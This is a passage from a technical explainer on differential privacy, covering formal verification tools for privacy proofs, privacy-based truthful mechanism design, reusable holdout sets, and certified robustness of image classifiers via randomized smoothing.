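| n = number of patients over 40 | n differs by at most 1 | 0 |
| y = n + Laplace noise of scale 1/ε | The verifier can treat y as equal | ε |
| Publish y, rounded to the nearest ten | The published numbers are equal | ε |

Composition justifies adding up the costs, and post-processing invariance makes the last line free.

### Types that record sensitivity

A type is a label, such as "number" or "list of dates", that a programming language attaches to each part of a program. Before the program runs, the language checks that the labels fit together. In Fuzz, a language that Jason Reed and Benjamin Pierce introduced in 2010, a function's type also records its sensitivity. A function has sensitivity s if its outputs are never more than s times as far apart as its inputs.

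Measuring sensitivity requires a distance for each kind of value. The distance between two datasets is the number of records to add or remove to turn one into the other, and the distance between two numbers is their difference. The distance between two output distributions is the largest privacy loss of any output, in either direction. With these distances, a program that takes a dataset and returns a random output has sensitivity ε exactly when it is ε-differentially private.

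A noisy count of patients over 40 is a chain of three functions:

noisyCount(db) = addNoise(size(filter(over40, db)))

Fuzz derives its type from the inside out:

1. **filter** takes a dataset and returns a dataset. One extra record in the input adds at most one record to the result, so the sensitivity is 1.
2. **size** takes a dataset and returns a number. One extra record raises it by 1, so the sensitivity is again 1.
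3. **addNoise** takes a number and returns a distribution. With Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, moving the centre by 1 creates a privacy loss of at most ε, so the sensitivity is ε.

Fuzz multiplies the sensitivities of functions in a chain, which gives 1 × 1 × ε = ε. If the program doubled the count before adding the noise, the result would be 2ε. When a program uses the dataset in two places, Fuzz adds the sensitivities, so the result for two noisy counts is also 2ε. A sum of uncapped incomes has infinite sensitivity, so Fuzz can't derive a finite ε for a program that adds noise to it.

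The programmer does not have to write a proof. Marco Gaboardi and colleagues later extended the types so that ε can depend on other values in the program, such as the number of rounds in a loop. But in *Modular Verification of Differential Privacy in Probabilistic Higher-Order Separation Logic* (2026), Haselwarter, Aguirre and colleagues note that most type systems of this kind don't handle variables that change during a run, and that their complicated types are hard to add to mainstream languages.

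Fuzz's rules also can't prove the small ε that the sparse vector technique achieves. If the program adds Laplace noise of scale 4/ε to each count, Fuzz adds ε/4 to the total for each count, which comes to 25ε for 100 counts, even if only one of them is above the threshold.

### Matching the random draws

The sparse vector technique needs a more flexible argument. Gilles Barthe and colleagues developed a relational program logic called apRHL, a set of rules for proving statements about two runs of a program. Its main tool is a coupling, which matches each random draw in one run with a draw in the other. A match adds c to ε if the first draw is at most e^c times as likely in its run as the second is in its own.

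Suppose the two runs add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to the numbers a₁ and a₂, giving y₁ and y₂. The general Laplace rule lets the prover choose any shift k and assume that

y₂ = y₁ + k, at a cost of ε · |a₁ + k − a₂|

The rule holds because the density of y₁ depends on its distance from a₁, the density of y₁ + k depends on its distance from a₂, and these distances differ by at most |a₁ + k − a₂|. With k = 0, the outputs are equal and the rule bounds the privacy loss by ε times the difference between the true values, as in the ordinary Laplace mechanism. With k = a₂ − a₁, both runs use the same noise, so there is no privacy loss from this step, but the outputs differ by as much as the true values do.

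A prover can establish ε-differential privacy by considering each possible output separately. For each output, the prover matches the random draws in the two runs, with a total privacy loss of at most ε, so that if the first run gives that output, the second does too. The matching can differ from one output to another.

Haselwarter and colleagues describe a version of the sparse vector technique that stops after the first "above". The threshold gets noise of scale 2/ε, each count gets noise of scale 4/ε, and one record changes each count by at most 1. Take the output in which the m-th count is the first "above":

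1. **The threshold.** Match the draws so that the noisy threshold is 1 higher in the second run. The true threshold is the same in both runs, so this costs ε/2.
2. **The earlier counts.** Use the same noise in both runs, for free. Each noisy count is at most 1 higher in the second run, and so is the threshold, so a count that was below it stays below.
3. **The m-th count.** Match the draws so that the noisy count is 1 higher in the second run. The true counts may differ by 1 in the other direction, so the draws may have to shift by 2, which costs 2 × ε/4 = ε/2. The count then reaches the threshold in both runs.

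The total is ε, no matter how many counts came before. *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning* (2017) also uses a coupling with parameter ε/2 for the threshold in its proof for a related version.

The same steps show where the faulty versions go wrong. Without noise on the counts, step 3 is impossible. Without a limit on the number of "above" answers, the privacy loss from step 3 keeps adding up. In the itemset version, the privacy loss is ε/4 for the threshold and 3ε/2 for each "above", which adds up to the (1 + 6c)ε/4 that Lyu and colleagues report. In the lecture notes, the program publishes the noisy count, so the count has to be the same in both runs, but the threshold is 1 higher in the second run and may exceed the count.

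However, someone has to find the right shifts and write a proof for each program. Haselwarter and colleagues also note that logics like apRHL generally cover only first-order programs, which don't pass functions to other functions. For programs that do, Barthe and colleagues built HOARe², a type system for pairs of runs, and used it to verify auctions in which bidders do best by telling the truth.

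### Automating part of the proof

In many privacy proofs, choosing the shifts is the only step that requires ingenuity. In LightDP, which Danfeng Zhang and Daniel Kifer introduced in 2017, the programmer writes the shift next to each random draw. LightDP then converts the program into one without randomness, adding a variable that tracks the ε used so far. A standard verification tool can check that this variable never exceeds the privacy budget.

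*Proving Differential Privacy with Shadow Execution* (2019) describes a successor, ShadowDP, that verifies the sparse vector technique from two short annotations. As in the coupling proof, one annotation shifts the threshold noise by 1, and the other shifts the noise on a count by 2 if the answer is "above" and by 0 otherwise. The programmer still had to supply a loop invariant, a statement that remains true after every round of the loop.

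In Fuzzi, a 2019 system by Hengchu Zhang and colleagues, an expert proves a difficult mechanism private once, in a logic based on apRHL, and adds it to the type system as a new rule. Ordinary programmers can then use the mechanism in larger programs, and the type checker calculates the total ε.

### SampCert and the noise in Amazon's service

Most of these tools assume that composition holds and that the source of noise is perfect. De Medeiros and colleagues built SampCert to prove both from basic mathematics. It contains more than 12,000 lines of proof in Lean, a language for programs and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step.

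SampCert avoids the rounding problem by adding whole numbers as noise. Its discrete Laplace distribution gives the number z a probability proportional to e^(−|z|/t), where t is the scale. To draw from it, one of the verified programs does the following:

1. It repeats a trial that succeeds with probability e^(−1/t) and counts the successes before the first failure.
2. It flips a fair coin to choose between plus and minus.
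3. It starts again if the result is minus zero, since zero would otherwise come up twice as often as it should.

The program uses exact fractions and builds all its random choices from random bytes. Any whole number is a possible output for both neighbouring datasets, so no output rules out either one. Amazon Web Services uses SampCert's verified noise generators in its differential privacy service. In a speed test, SampCert's Gaussian generator was more than twice as fast as an earlier implementation.

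De Medeiros and colleagues also verified complete mechanisms, including a histogram. The proof gives each of the n bins a budget of ε/n, shows that each noisy count stays within it, and adds up the privacy losses. The proof takes fewer than 50 lines, but its bound isn't the best possible. Adding or removing a record changes only one bin, so each bin can use the whole ε. For 20 bins at ε = 1, the simple version adds noise of scale 20 when a scale of 1 would be enough. An extension to SampCert gives a better bound.

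Amazon has not deployed these verified mechanisms, which would be harder to fit into its existing database software. The proof therefore covers the code that generates the noise but not the code that decides how much to add. The program for Backpropagation Clipping set the noise 4,096 times too small, and a verified generator would have produced noise of that size.

Amazon also has to trust the translation of the generators from Lean into Python and the operating system's random bytes. Another way of running the generators needs only 57 lines of trusted C++. Neither method rules out timing leaks, in which a program's running time reveals something about the noise. De Medeiros and colleagues hope to cover such leaks in future work.

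### Budgets that change during a run

Real privacy libraries track the total privacy loss, ε, while they run. They may use a privacy filter to keep ε within a limit, and a cache to avoid adding to it by returning the old noisy answer when an analyst repeats a question. Both rely on functions that store state between calls, which earlier verification systems could not handle, according to Haselwarter and colleagues.

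Haselwarter and colleagues used their logic, Clutch-DP, to verify a filter, a cache and an interactive sparse vector technique in Rocq, a proof assistant like Lean. Clutch-DP treats ε as a supply of credits. A step that adds Laplace noise uses up credits, and no rule allows a program to copy them. The filter stores the unused credits and releases some only if enough remain, so the proof works even when the analyst chooses each ε after seeing earlier answers. Returning a cached answer uses no credits.

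The filter was inspired by OpenDP's Python library, but the proofs are about programs in a small language built for the purpose. OpenDP's own code still relies on proofs written by hand, which a review board checks. The Clutch-DP proof would not cover a mistake in translating between the two languages.

Neither SampCert nor Clutch-DP covers continuous noise, which most theory of private training assumes. Tetsuya Sato and Yasuhiko Minamide covered it in 2025 with a library for the proof assistant Isabelle, though de Medeiros and colleagues point out that the library contains no runnable programs. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (Sato, 2026) extends this work to Rényi differential privacy, which limits a kind of average of the probability ratio instead of its maximum and gives tighter bounds for machine learning. The library includes the Gaussian mechanism and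 private gradient descent, but Sato calls the bound for gradient descent "rough".

### Cheaper proofs and the choice of definition

Proofs of this kind have become much quicker to write. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that this project took a few weeks. The result has about 15,000 times as many lines of proof as SampCert, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

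Rocq's kernel checks all those lines so that nobody has to read them, but people do have to read the statement that Claude proved. The statement is that each of 239 test programs for the libraries exits normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. It assumes a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux. EconoTimes notes that the libraries may still have other bugs. Claude also found and patched bugs along the way, some of which had gone unnoticed for years.

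This property came from tests the libraries already had, which fed them unusual inputs to see if they crashed. Anthropic turned the expected results into formal statements. Few other properties are so easy to state. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification and modelling. Keles likewise observes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that people used to ask how to prove something about a program and now ask what they can prove. Wayne gives the example of an app that recognizes birds, which nobody can verify without a formal definition of a bird.

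A proof assistant can't check whether a definition is a good one. If neighbouring datasets are defined as those that differ in one hospital visit, it will accept a proof that a mechanism protects individual visits, even if the hospital meant to protect patients. It would also accept a proof that the three-bit mechanism of Bai and colleagues has a Pufferfish ε of zero, although a few runs of the mechanism usually reveal the whole database.

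## Truthful reporting and reusable data

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change an output, which is useful even when nobody needs privacy. Researchers have used this limit to give people less reason to lie when they report information, and to let analysts test many ideas on the same data without misleading themselves.

### Why lying gains little

Mechanism design is the study of how to make joint decisions from information that self-interested people report. A mechanism is a rule that turns everyone's reports into an outcome, such as a price or the site of a school. It is truthful if nobody can do better by lying, whatever the others report. In a second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Someone who values a painting at $100 gains nothing by bidding $90, because her bid affects whether she wins but not what she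 pays.

Truthfulness in this sense, which HOARe² can verify for auctions, concerns the incentives of people who report to a mechanism. It differs from the honesty of a system that makes its own assertions, such as a chatbot.

McSherry and Talwar showed in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007) that every differentially private mechanism is approximately truthful. Let u(o) be the benefit that a person gets from outcome o, and suppose it is never negative. Let x be the list of reports if she tells the truth and x′ the same list if she lies. The two lists are neighbouring, so with δ = 0 her expected benefit from lying is

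E[u(M(x′))] = Σ u(o) · Pr[M(x′) = o] ≤ e^ε · Σ u(o) · Pr[M(x) = o] = e^ε · E[u(M(x))]

Lying therefore multiplies her expected benefit by at most e^ε. If benefits are between 0 and 1, she gains at most e^ε − 1, which is about 0.105 at ε = 0.1. The designer doesn't need to know what she wants, because the bound holds for every function u.

The converse is also true, as Roth (2014) shows in the lecture notes *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*. For any event S, a person could receive a benefit of 1 if S happens and 0 otherwise. Her expected benefit is then the probability of S, so the inequality above becomes the definition of differential privacy. Roth warns that the ratio bound can fail when benefits may be negative, since an expected benefit of zero could become positive. For benefits between −1 and 1, *Mechanism Design and Differential Privacy*,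 by Nissim and Xiao, still bounds the gain by 2(e^ε − 1).

### Groups and repeated reports

Many truthful mechanisms fail when people collude. Suppose three bidders in the second-price auction value the painting at $100, $80 and $30. If the second bidder agrees to bid only $30, the winner pays $30 instead of $80, and the two can share the $50 saved. Truthfulness can also fail across a series of auctions. A bidder who wants only one of two similar paintings may bid below her value for the first, hoping to get the second more cheaply.

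Differentially private mechanisms limit both problems. By group privacy, k people who lie together can multiply their total expected benefit by at most e^(kε). With ten people and ε = 0.01, the increase is at most 10.5%. In a talk also called *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, Avigad (2008) adds that payments within the group don't affect this bound, because they leave the group's total benefit unchanged.

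Because differential privacy composes, its limit on what a person can gain by lying extends to repeated reports. If she lies to two mechanisms, each with parameter ε, she can multiply her expected benefit by at most e^(2ε), even if that benefit depends on both outcomes together. In *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, Pai and Roth (2018) contrast this guarantee with exactly truthful mechanisms, which in general offer no such protection against collusion or repetition.

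### The exponential mechanism

Adding noise to a decision can ruin it. Suppose a company wants to set a single price for an app that costs nothing to copy. Of its 1,000 potential buyers, 300 value the app at $1.10, 400 at $0.80 and 300 at $0.50. A price of $0.70 brings in $490. If Laplace noise raised the price to $0.81, the 400 people who value the app at $0.80 would not buy it, and revenue would fall to $243.

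McSherry and Talwar's exponential mechanism instead chooses from a list of options and favours the better ones. The designer supplies a quality score q(x, r) for each option r, which here is the revenue at that price. The mechanism chooses r with probability proportional to

exp( ε · q(x, r) / (2Δ) )

where Δ is the most that one report can change the score of any option. A changed report alters each of these weights by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). It also alters their sum by at most e^(ε/2), so the probability of any option changes by at most e^ε.

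In the app example, one buyer can change the revenue at a given price by at most that price, so Δ = 1. With three possible prices and truthful reports, the probabilities are:

| Price | Buyers | Revenue | Probability at ε = 0.1 | Probability at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 300 | $300 | 0.007% | 19.1% |
| $0.70 | 700 | $490 | 98.9% | 49.4% |
| $0.40 | 1,000 | $400 | 1.1% | 31.5% |

Expected revenue is about $489 at ε = 0.1 and $425 at ε = 0.01. In general, the chosen option's score is within (2Δ/ε) · ln(m/β) of the best with probability at least 1 − β, where m is the number of options. For three prices, ε = 0.1 and β = 1%, revenue is within $114 of the best with probability at least 99%. The bound would still be $114 with a million buyers, when revenue would be about $490,000.

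### When every report is nearly optimal

Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010) object in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* that this argument gives people no reason to prefer the truth to a lie. If no report has much effect on the outcome, every report, true or false, is nearly optimal.

A buyer can even gain by lying. If she values the app at $1.10 but reports $0.50, she makes the lowest price slightly more likely. At ε = 0.1 this gains her only about a hundredth of a cent, but a low report helps her whatever the others do. If everyone reports $0.50, the mechanism almost certainly chooses $0.40. Nissim and colleagues give a similar example in which such lies cut revenue in half. The bound for groups doesn't prevent this, since e^(kε) is enormous when k is the number of buyers in the whole market.

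The seller can partly solve the problem by making reports binding, as Pai and Roth suggest, so that only people who reported at least the chosen price get the app. The buyer who claimed $0.50 would then go without the app 98.9% of the time. But she could report $0.80 at almost no risk, because the price is hardly ever $1.00.

People may also report truthfully if lying would gain them little. Leung and Lui (2012) argue in *Bayesian Mechanism Design with Efficiency, Privacy, and Approximate Truthfulness* that people often find it hard to work out a profitable lie and may feel bad about lying. That is plausible for complicated decisions, but anyone can see that a low report might lower a price.

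### A lottery that punishes lies

Nissim and colleagues make truth strictly better by occasionally running a mechanism whose only purpose is to punish lies:

1. With probability 1 − q, the designer runs the exponential mechanism and lets people respond to the outcome as they like.
2. With probability q, the designer picks an outcome at random, ignoring the reports, and holds each person to the choice that would be best if her report were true.

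In the app example, suppose the random price is $0.70. A buyer who values the app at $0.80 but reports $0.50 can't buy it and misses a gain of $0.10. A buyer who values it at $0.50 but reports $0.80 has to buy it and loses $0.20. For every possible lie, at least one of the three prices costs the liar $0.10 or more, so the average loss in these runs is at least $0.033.

A buyer gains less than 2ε by lying to the exponential mechanism when ε is below 1. Telling the truth is therefore the best choice if q times the average loss is at least 2ε. With q = 5%, an ε of 0.0008 is small enough. An ε this small adds far too much noise for 1,000 buyers, since the three prices would be almost equally likely. With a million buyers in the same proportions, the mechanism would choose $0.70 almost every time, and the random prices would cost the seller about 1% of revenue.

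More closely spaced prices require an even larger market. Nissim and Xiao describe a version with 100 prices one cent apart, where a lie may cost only $0.00005 on average in a random run. At q = 5%, ε would have to be below about 1/800,000.

Punishment would not work without the limit on each person's influence. Suppose the seller always chose the best price, and everyone else reported a very low value. A buyer with a high value could raise the price by almost a dollar by telling the truth, so a small chance of punishment would not stop her from lying. The method also fails for goals that one person can change greatly. For example, in an auction of a single item that nobody wants, one new bidder can raise the possible revenue from zero to the full price.

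The lottery may sacrifice privacy, because a forced purchase depends directly on the buyer's report. Leung and Lui propose checking a few participants instead, which works for facts such as income, age or address but not for how much someone values an app.

### Payments that make truth optimal

*The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* (Huang and Kannan, 2012) shows how to make truthful reporting exactly optimal by charging people, while keeping the privacy guarantee. The method applies when the quality score is social welfare, the sum of everyone's reported benefits.

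The exponential mechanism then has a useful property known from statistical physics. Among all probability distributions ν over the outcomes, it uses the one that maximizes

expected welfare + (2/ε) · H(ν)

where H is entropy, a measure of how random the distribution is. Huang and Kannan charge each person the amount by which her report lowers this total for everyone else. Her own expected benefit minus the payment then equals the whole total, calculated with her true benefit, minus an amount that depends only on the other reports. The mechanism maximizes that total if she tells the truth, so no lie can improve her position.

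Suppose a town uses a differentially private mechanism with ε = 1 to choose between a park and a library. Ana values the park at 0.5 and the library at 0, and the other residents value each at 10 in total.

| Ana's reported value for the park | Chance of the park | Payment | Expected benefit after payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 (the truth) | 56.2% | 0.016 | 0.266 |
| 1 | 62.2% | 0.061 | 0.251 |

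Without payments, she would do best to exaggerate, which would raise her expected benefit from 0.281 to 0.311.

This generalizes the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which people pay for the harm their reports cause to others, and approaches it as ε grows without limit. However, a town may not be able to charge people for their votes or school places. Ana gains on average by taking part, but she may pay and still get the library. Huang and Kannan show that no useful private mechanism can rule out such losses in every case. The payments also depend on other people's reports, so they need their own noise to stay private.

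### Why a test set wears out

Someone who builds a predictive model usually sets aside part of the data, called a holdout set, to test it. Because the model was built without these examples, its accuracy on them is a fair estimate of its accuracy on new data. But an analyst who sees the result, changes the model and tests it again has used the holdout set to build the second model. After many rounds, the model may fit chance patterns in that set. This can happen in machine learning competitions, where entrants submit many versions and see a score for each.

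Differential privacy limits this overfitting for the same reason that it limits the gain from lying. Suppose an ε-private procedure uses the holdout set to choose a function f with values between 0 and 1. For example, f might be 1 for the records that a chosen model classifies correctly and 0 for the rest. Take one holdout record z, and compare this with choosing f after replacing z by another random record from the same population. Each possible f is at most e^ε times as likely in the first case as in the second. In the second case, z played no part in the choice and is as good as new data. Therefore

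expected average of f on the holdout set ≤ e^ε · expected average of f on new data

At ε = 0.1, the holdout score is at most 10.5% too high on average. Stronger theorems also limit the chance of a large error in a single analysis.

Composition and post-processing are crucial here, according to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). The analyst can study the private answers in any way and use them to choose the next question, and the total ε still limits overfitting. Statisticians already knew that a procedure generalizes well if small changes to the data barely affect it, but their measures of stability did not compose, so a series of stable steps could be unstable.

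### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called Thresholdout in *The reusable holdout* (2015). The analyst can use the training data freely but can reach the holdout set only through the algorithm. For each statistic that the analyst submits, such as a model's accuracy, it does the following:

1. It calculates the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
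2. If the two differ by less than a noisy threshold, it returns the training average.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average plus Laplace noise.

As in the sparse vector technique, an answer uses little of the privacy budget when the averages agree, because the analyst learns only that they agree. The number of questions can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number for which the averages disagree grows no faster than the square of that size.

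Dwork and colleagues tested the algorithm on data with nothing to find. They gave 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records a random label, +1 or −1, and 10,000 random variables unrelated to it. No classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. Their simulated analyst followed a common strategy:

1. Pick the k variables most strongly correlated with the label in the training set.
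2. Keep those whose correlation in the holdout set has the same sign and is also above a threshold.
3. Let the remaining variables vote on the label, and measure the accuracy of the vote on the holdout set.

With k = 500, the ordinary holdout set gave an average accuracy of over 63% across 100 repetitions, because the analyst had used it to select variables that happened to work on it. Chance correlations in samples of this size are typically about 0.01, which is negligible for one variable. But if 500 independent variables each have a correlation of 0.015 with the label in the holdout set, their combined vote is right about 63% of the time on that set.

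With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was close to 50%, according to KDnuggets' *Big Idea To Avoid Overfitting* (2015). This figure could be off by up to 0.04, because the algorithm returned the training average whenever the training and holdout sets agreed within about that much. In a second experiment, the researchers gave 20 of the variables a weak real connection to the label. The analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout, so the method had not hidden all the useful information.

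Both experiments used artificial data and one simple strategy, but the theorem covers any strategy. It assumes that the records are independent samples from one population, and no algorithm of this kind can help if the holdout set differs from the population the analyst cares about.

The quadratic limit is also hard to avoid. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) cites proofs that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about n² adaptive questions from n records. By contrast, *The Generic Holdout* notes that the same data may answer exponentially many questions if they are fixed in advance. But the proofs of the quadratic limit assume an adversary who already knows the true distribution and is trying to cause errors, so an ordinary scientist may get accurate answers to more questions.

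The same paper by Dwork and colleagues shows that keeping answers short can also protect a holdout set, without differential privacy. If an analyst has received 20 yes-or-no answers, there are about a million possible sequences of answers, each leading to some next analysis. If each of those analyses would mislead with probability at most one in a billion on fresh data, the chance that the chosen one misleads is at most about 0.1%. This method gives no privacy, since a single yes or no can reveal someone's diagnosis.

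## Robustness to altered inputs and poisoned data

An image classifier can change its answer when someone alters a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Many early defences failed once attackers adapted to them. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) built PixelDP, a defence with a proof, by treating the picture as a database and its pixels as the records.

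| | Privacy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A dataset | An image |
| Neighbouring inputs | Differ in one person's record | Differ by a distance of at most r |
| Output | A statistic or a trained model | A score for each possible label |
| What the guarantee limits | What an observer learns about one person | How far a small alteration can move the scores |

The distance is usually Euclidean: the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

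### From privacy to a stable prediction

PixelDP adds Laplace or Gaussian noise to the image or to the output of an early layer of the network, which makes the noisy result differentially private with respect to the pixels. Later layers only process this result, so by post-processing invariance the label scores are also differentially private, however complicated those layers are. PixelDP runs the network many times with fresh noise, averages each label's score and picks the label with the highest average.

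The average scores obey the same kind of limit as the expected benefits in mechanism design. Moving to a neighbouring image changes each average by at most a factor e^ε, plus δ because scores lie between 0 and 1. Let s₁ be the average score of the winning label and s₂ the highest average of any other label. An alteration can lower s₁ to no less than (s₁ − δ)/e^ε and raise s₂ to no more than e^ε · s₂ + δ. The winner therefore stays the same if

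s₁ > e^(2ε) · s₂ + (1 + e^ε) · δ

With δ = 0 and average scores of 0.9 and 0.1, this holds as long as ε is below ln 3, about 1.1.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, 60% of PixelDP's predictions were correct and certified as stable for alterations up to a distance of 0.1. The noise lowered ordinary accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. PixelDP gives the people in the training data no privacy, because it limits the influence of pixels, not training records.

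### The exact radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, replaced the privacy bound with an exact one. Their version classifies many copies of the image, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every pixel value, and returns the most common label. Suppose the classifier gives a noisy copy the top label with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂. The answer then stays the same for every alteration shorter than

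R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, this gives R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. PixelDP's condition, with the best choice of ε and δ, certifies only about 0.2 for the same image.

With two labels, A and B, the proof goes as follows:

1. An attacker moves the image by some vector v. The whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it.
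2. The proof assumes nothing about the classifier except that label A covers at least 90% of the original cloud.
3. In the worst case, A covers exactly the 90% that lies farthest back from the direction of the move. The boundary is then flat, perpendicular to v and 1.28σ ahead of the original centre.
4. After the move, A's share of the cloud is Φ(1.28 − ‖v‖/σ). This stays above one half until ‖v‖ reaches 1.28σ, or 0.64.

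No one can certify a radius larger than 0.64 from these two probabilities alone, because a classifier with this boundary changes its answer just beyond that distance.

### Estimating the probabilities

Nobody can calculate p₁ exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Classify another 100,000 copies and count how many get that label.
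3. Calculate a lower limit on p₁ that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, use it for p₁ and one minus the limit for p₂, and return the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the label, the certified radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.63. If only 100 copies were sampled and 90 got the label, the radius would be 0.38. Even if all 100,000 copies get the label, the radius is only 1.9, because a finite sample can't show that p₁ equals 1.

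The confidence level accounts for chance in the sampling. For any one image, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning too large a radius, so a service that certified a million images might issue up to a thousand false certificates. Certifying an ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a 2019 graphics card, while an uncertified prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification nearly tenfold by calculating the effect of the noise on a linear approximation of the network.

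Step 4 also wastes information when there are many labels, as *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains. If the top label has probability 0.45 and no other exceeds 0.10, the full formula gives a radius of 0.29 at σ = 0.5, but the procedure abstains.

### Composition carries over too

The exact proof did not use differential privacy, and for some years the two subjects developed separately. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) reconnected them through a form of differential privacy that replaces ε and δ with the error rates of the best possible test for telling neighbouring inputs apart. For Gaussian noise, these error rates depend only on μ = r/σ, the size of the alteration in standard deviations of the noise, and they give exactly the radius above.

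The privacy version adds a composition rule, under which the μ values of successive steps combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, even if each step depends on earlier results. A defence can therefore process an image several times, with noise σᵢ on the i-th pass, and the radius formula is the same as for a single pass with noise σ, where 1/σ² is the sum of the 1/σᵢ². For example, two passes with noise 0.71 are equivalent in this formula to one pass with noise of about 0.5.

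Lyu and colleagues use the first look to find the relevant part of the image and mask the rest. If an attacker may change every pixel by a small amount, masking removes most of the total change, so the second look needs less noise. On ImageNet, the largest gain in certified accuracy was from 48.9% to 50.5%, for changes of up to 0.001 per pixel value, or a quarter of one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The gain was much larger when the task was to decide whether a mouth was slightly open in randomly cropped photographs of faces, where most of the image was irrelevant. At σ = 0.5 and changes of up to 0.004, certified accuracy on this task rose from 45.0% to 79.3%.

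*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends this to a diffusion model, which turns pure noise into an image over many small steps. Each step pulls the result towards the real input and uses part of a fixed budget, and a privacy filter stops this when the budget runs out. The benefit is less clear here. With σ = 2.0, the method classified 32.0% of 250 ImageNet photographs correctly with statistical confidence, compared with 26.8% for a simpler method that removes the noise in one step. With σ = 1.0, the simpler method did slightly better.

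### Certified accuracy today

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a system both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. ImageNet results have improved since 2019, mainly because diffusion models can now clean the noisy copies before the classifier sees them:

| System | Unaltered images | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, best σ for each radius | 57–67% | 49% | 37% | 19% |
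| Diffusion cleaning, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 0% |
| Diffusion cleaning, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 24.0% |
| Dual smoothing, σ chosen for each image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

The last three rows come from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025). The zero is a result of sampling, because no radius above 1.6 is possible with 10,000 copies and σ = 0.5. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognize. Dual smoothing therefore uses one smoothed model to choose σ for each image and another to classify it, and certifies the smaller of their two radii. Sun and colleagues report relative gains of up to 17.1% on ImageNet over an earlier method that also adapts the noise. However, fixed noise of 0.5 does better than dual smoothing at radii up to 1.5, and the earlier method does better at 2.0.

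More computation can raise certified accuracy. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists 67.0% at radius 1.0 for DensePure, which cleans each noisy copy of an image in many steps and takes votes, but certifying one image took about 36 minutes.

A network can also be certified without adding noise. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build every layer so that it never increases the distance between two inputs. Each layer then has sensitivity at most 1, and so does the whole network, by the multiplication rule that Fuzz uses for programs. If the network separates two labels by the sign of a score, an image with score 0.8 keeps its label until it has moved by at least 0.8. These certificates have no failure probability, but the largest model, with two billion parameters, reaches only 22.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet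 at radius 1.0.

Simple images are much easier. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports 93.98% on the MNIST digits even when every pixel may change by 30% of its range.

### What a small distance leaves out

Cohen and colleagues note that an alteration of length 1.0 could change one pixel value by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. A road-sign sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes all three colour values of each pixel by half their range has a length of about 17. Shifting the whole picture sideways by one pixel can also produce a large length, though a person would hardly see the difference. *Position* (2025) therefore argues that certified robustness does not yet imply model security.

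The guarantee is especially weak if the attacker may change every pixel value a little. In an image with d values, changing each by c gives a total change of length c√d, so a Euclidean radius R covers changes of only up to R/√d per value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is 388. A radius of 0.64 therefore covers changes of up to 0.0016 per value, less than half a brightness step. Lyu and colleagues cite proofs that this factor of √d is unavoidable for a large family of noise distributions.

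Larger images can tolerate more noise, so increasing the image size does not always weaken the guarantee. If an image has four times as many pixels in each direction but no new detail, averaging blocks of 16 pixels cuts the noise by a factor of four. The defender can then use four times as much noise, and the radius grows by the same factor as √d. The guarantee does weaken when the extra pixels contain irrelevant detail. Noise can also push the copies outside a label's region, and *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that, for a bounded region, the largest possible radius shrinks as the number of dimensions grows.

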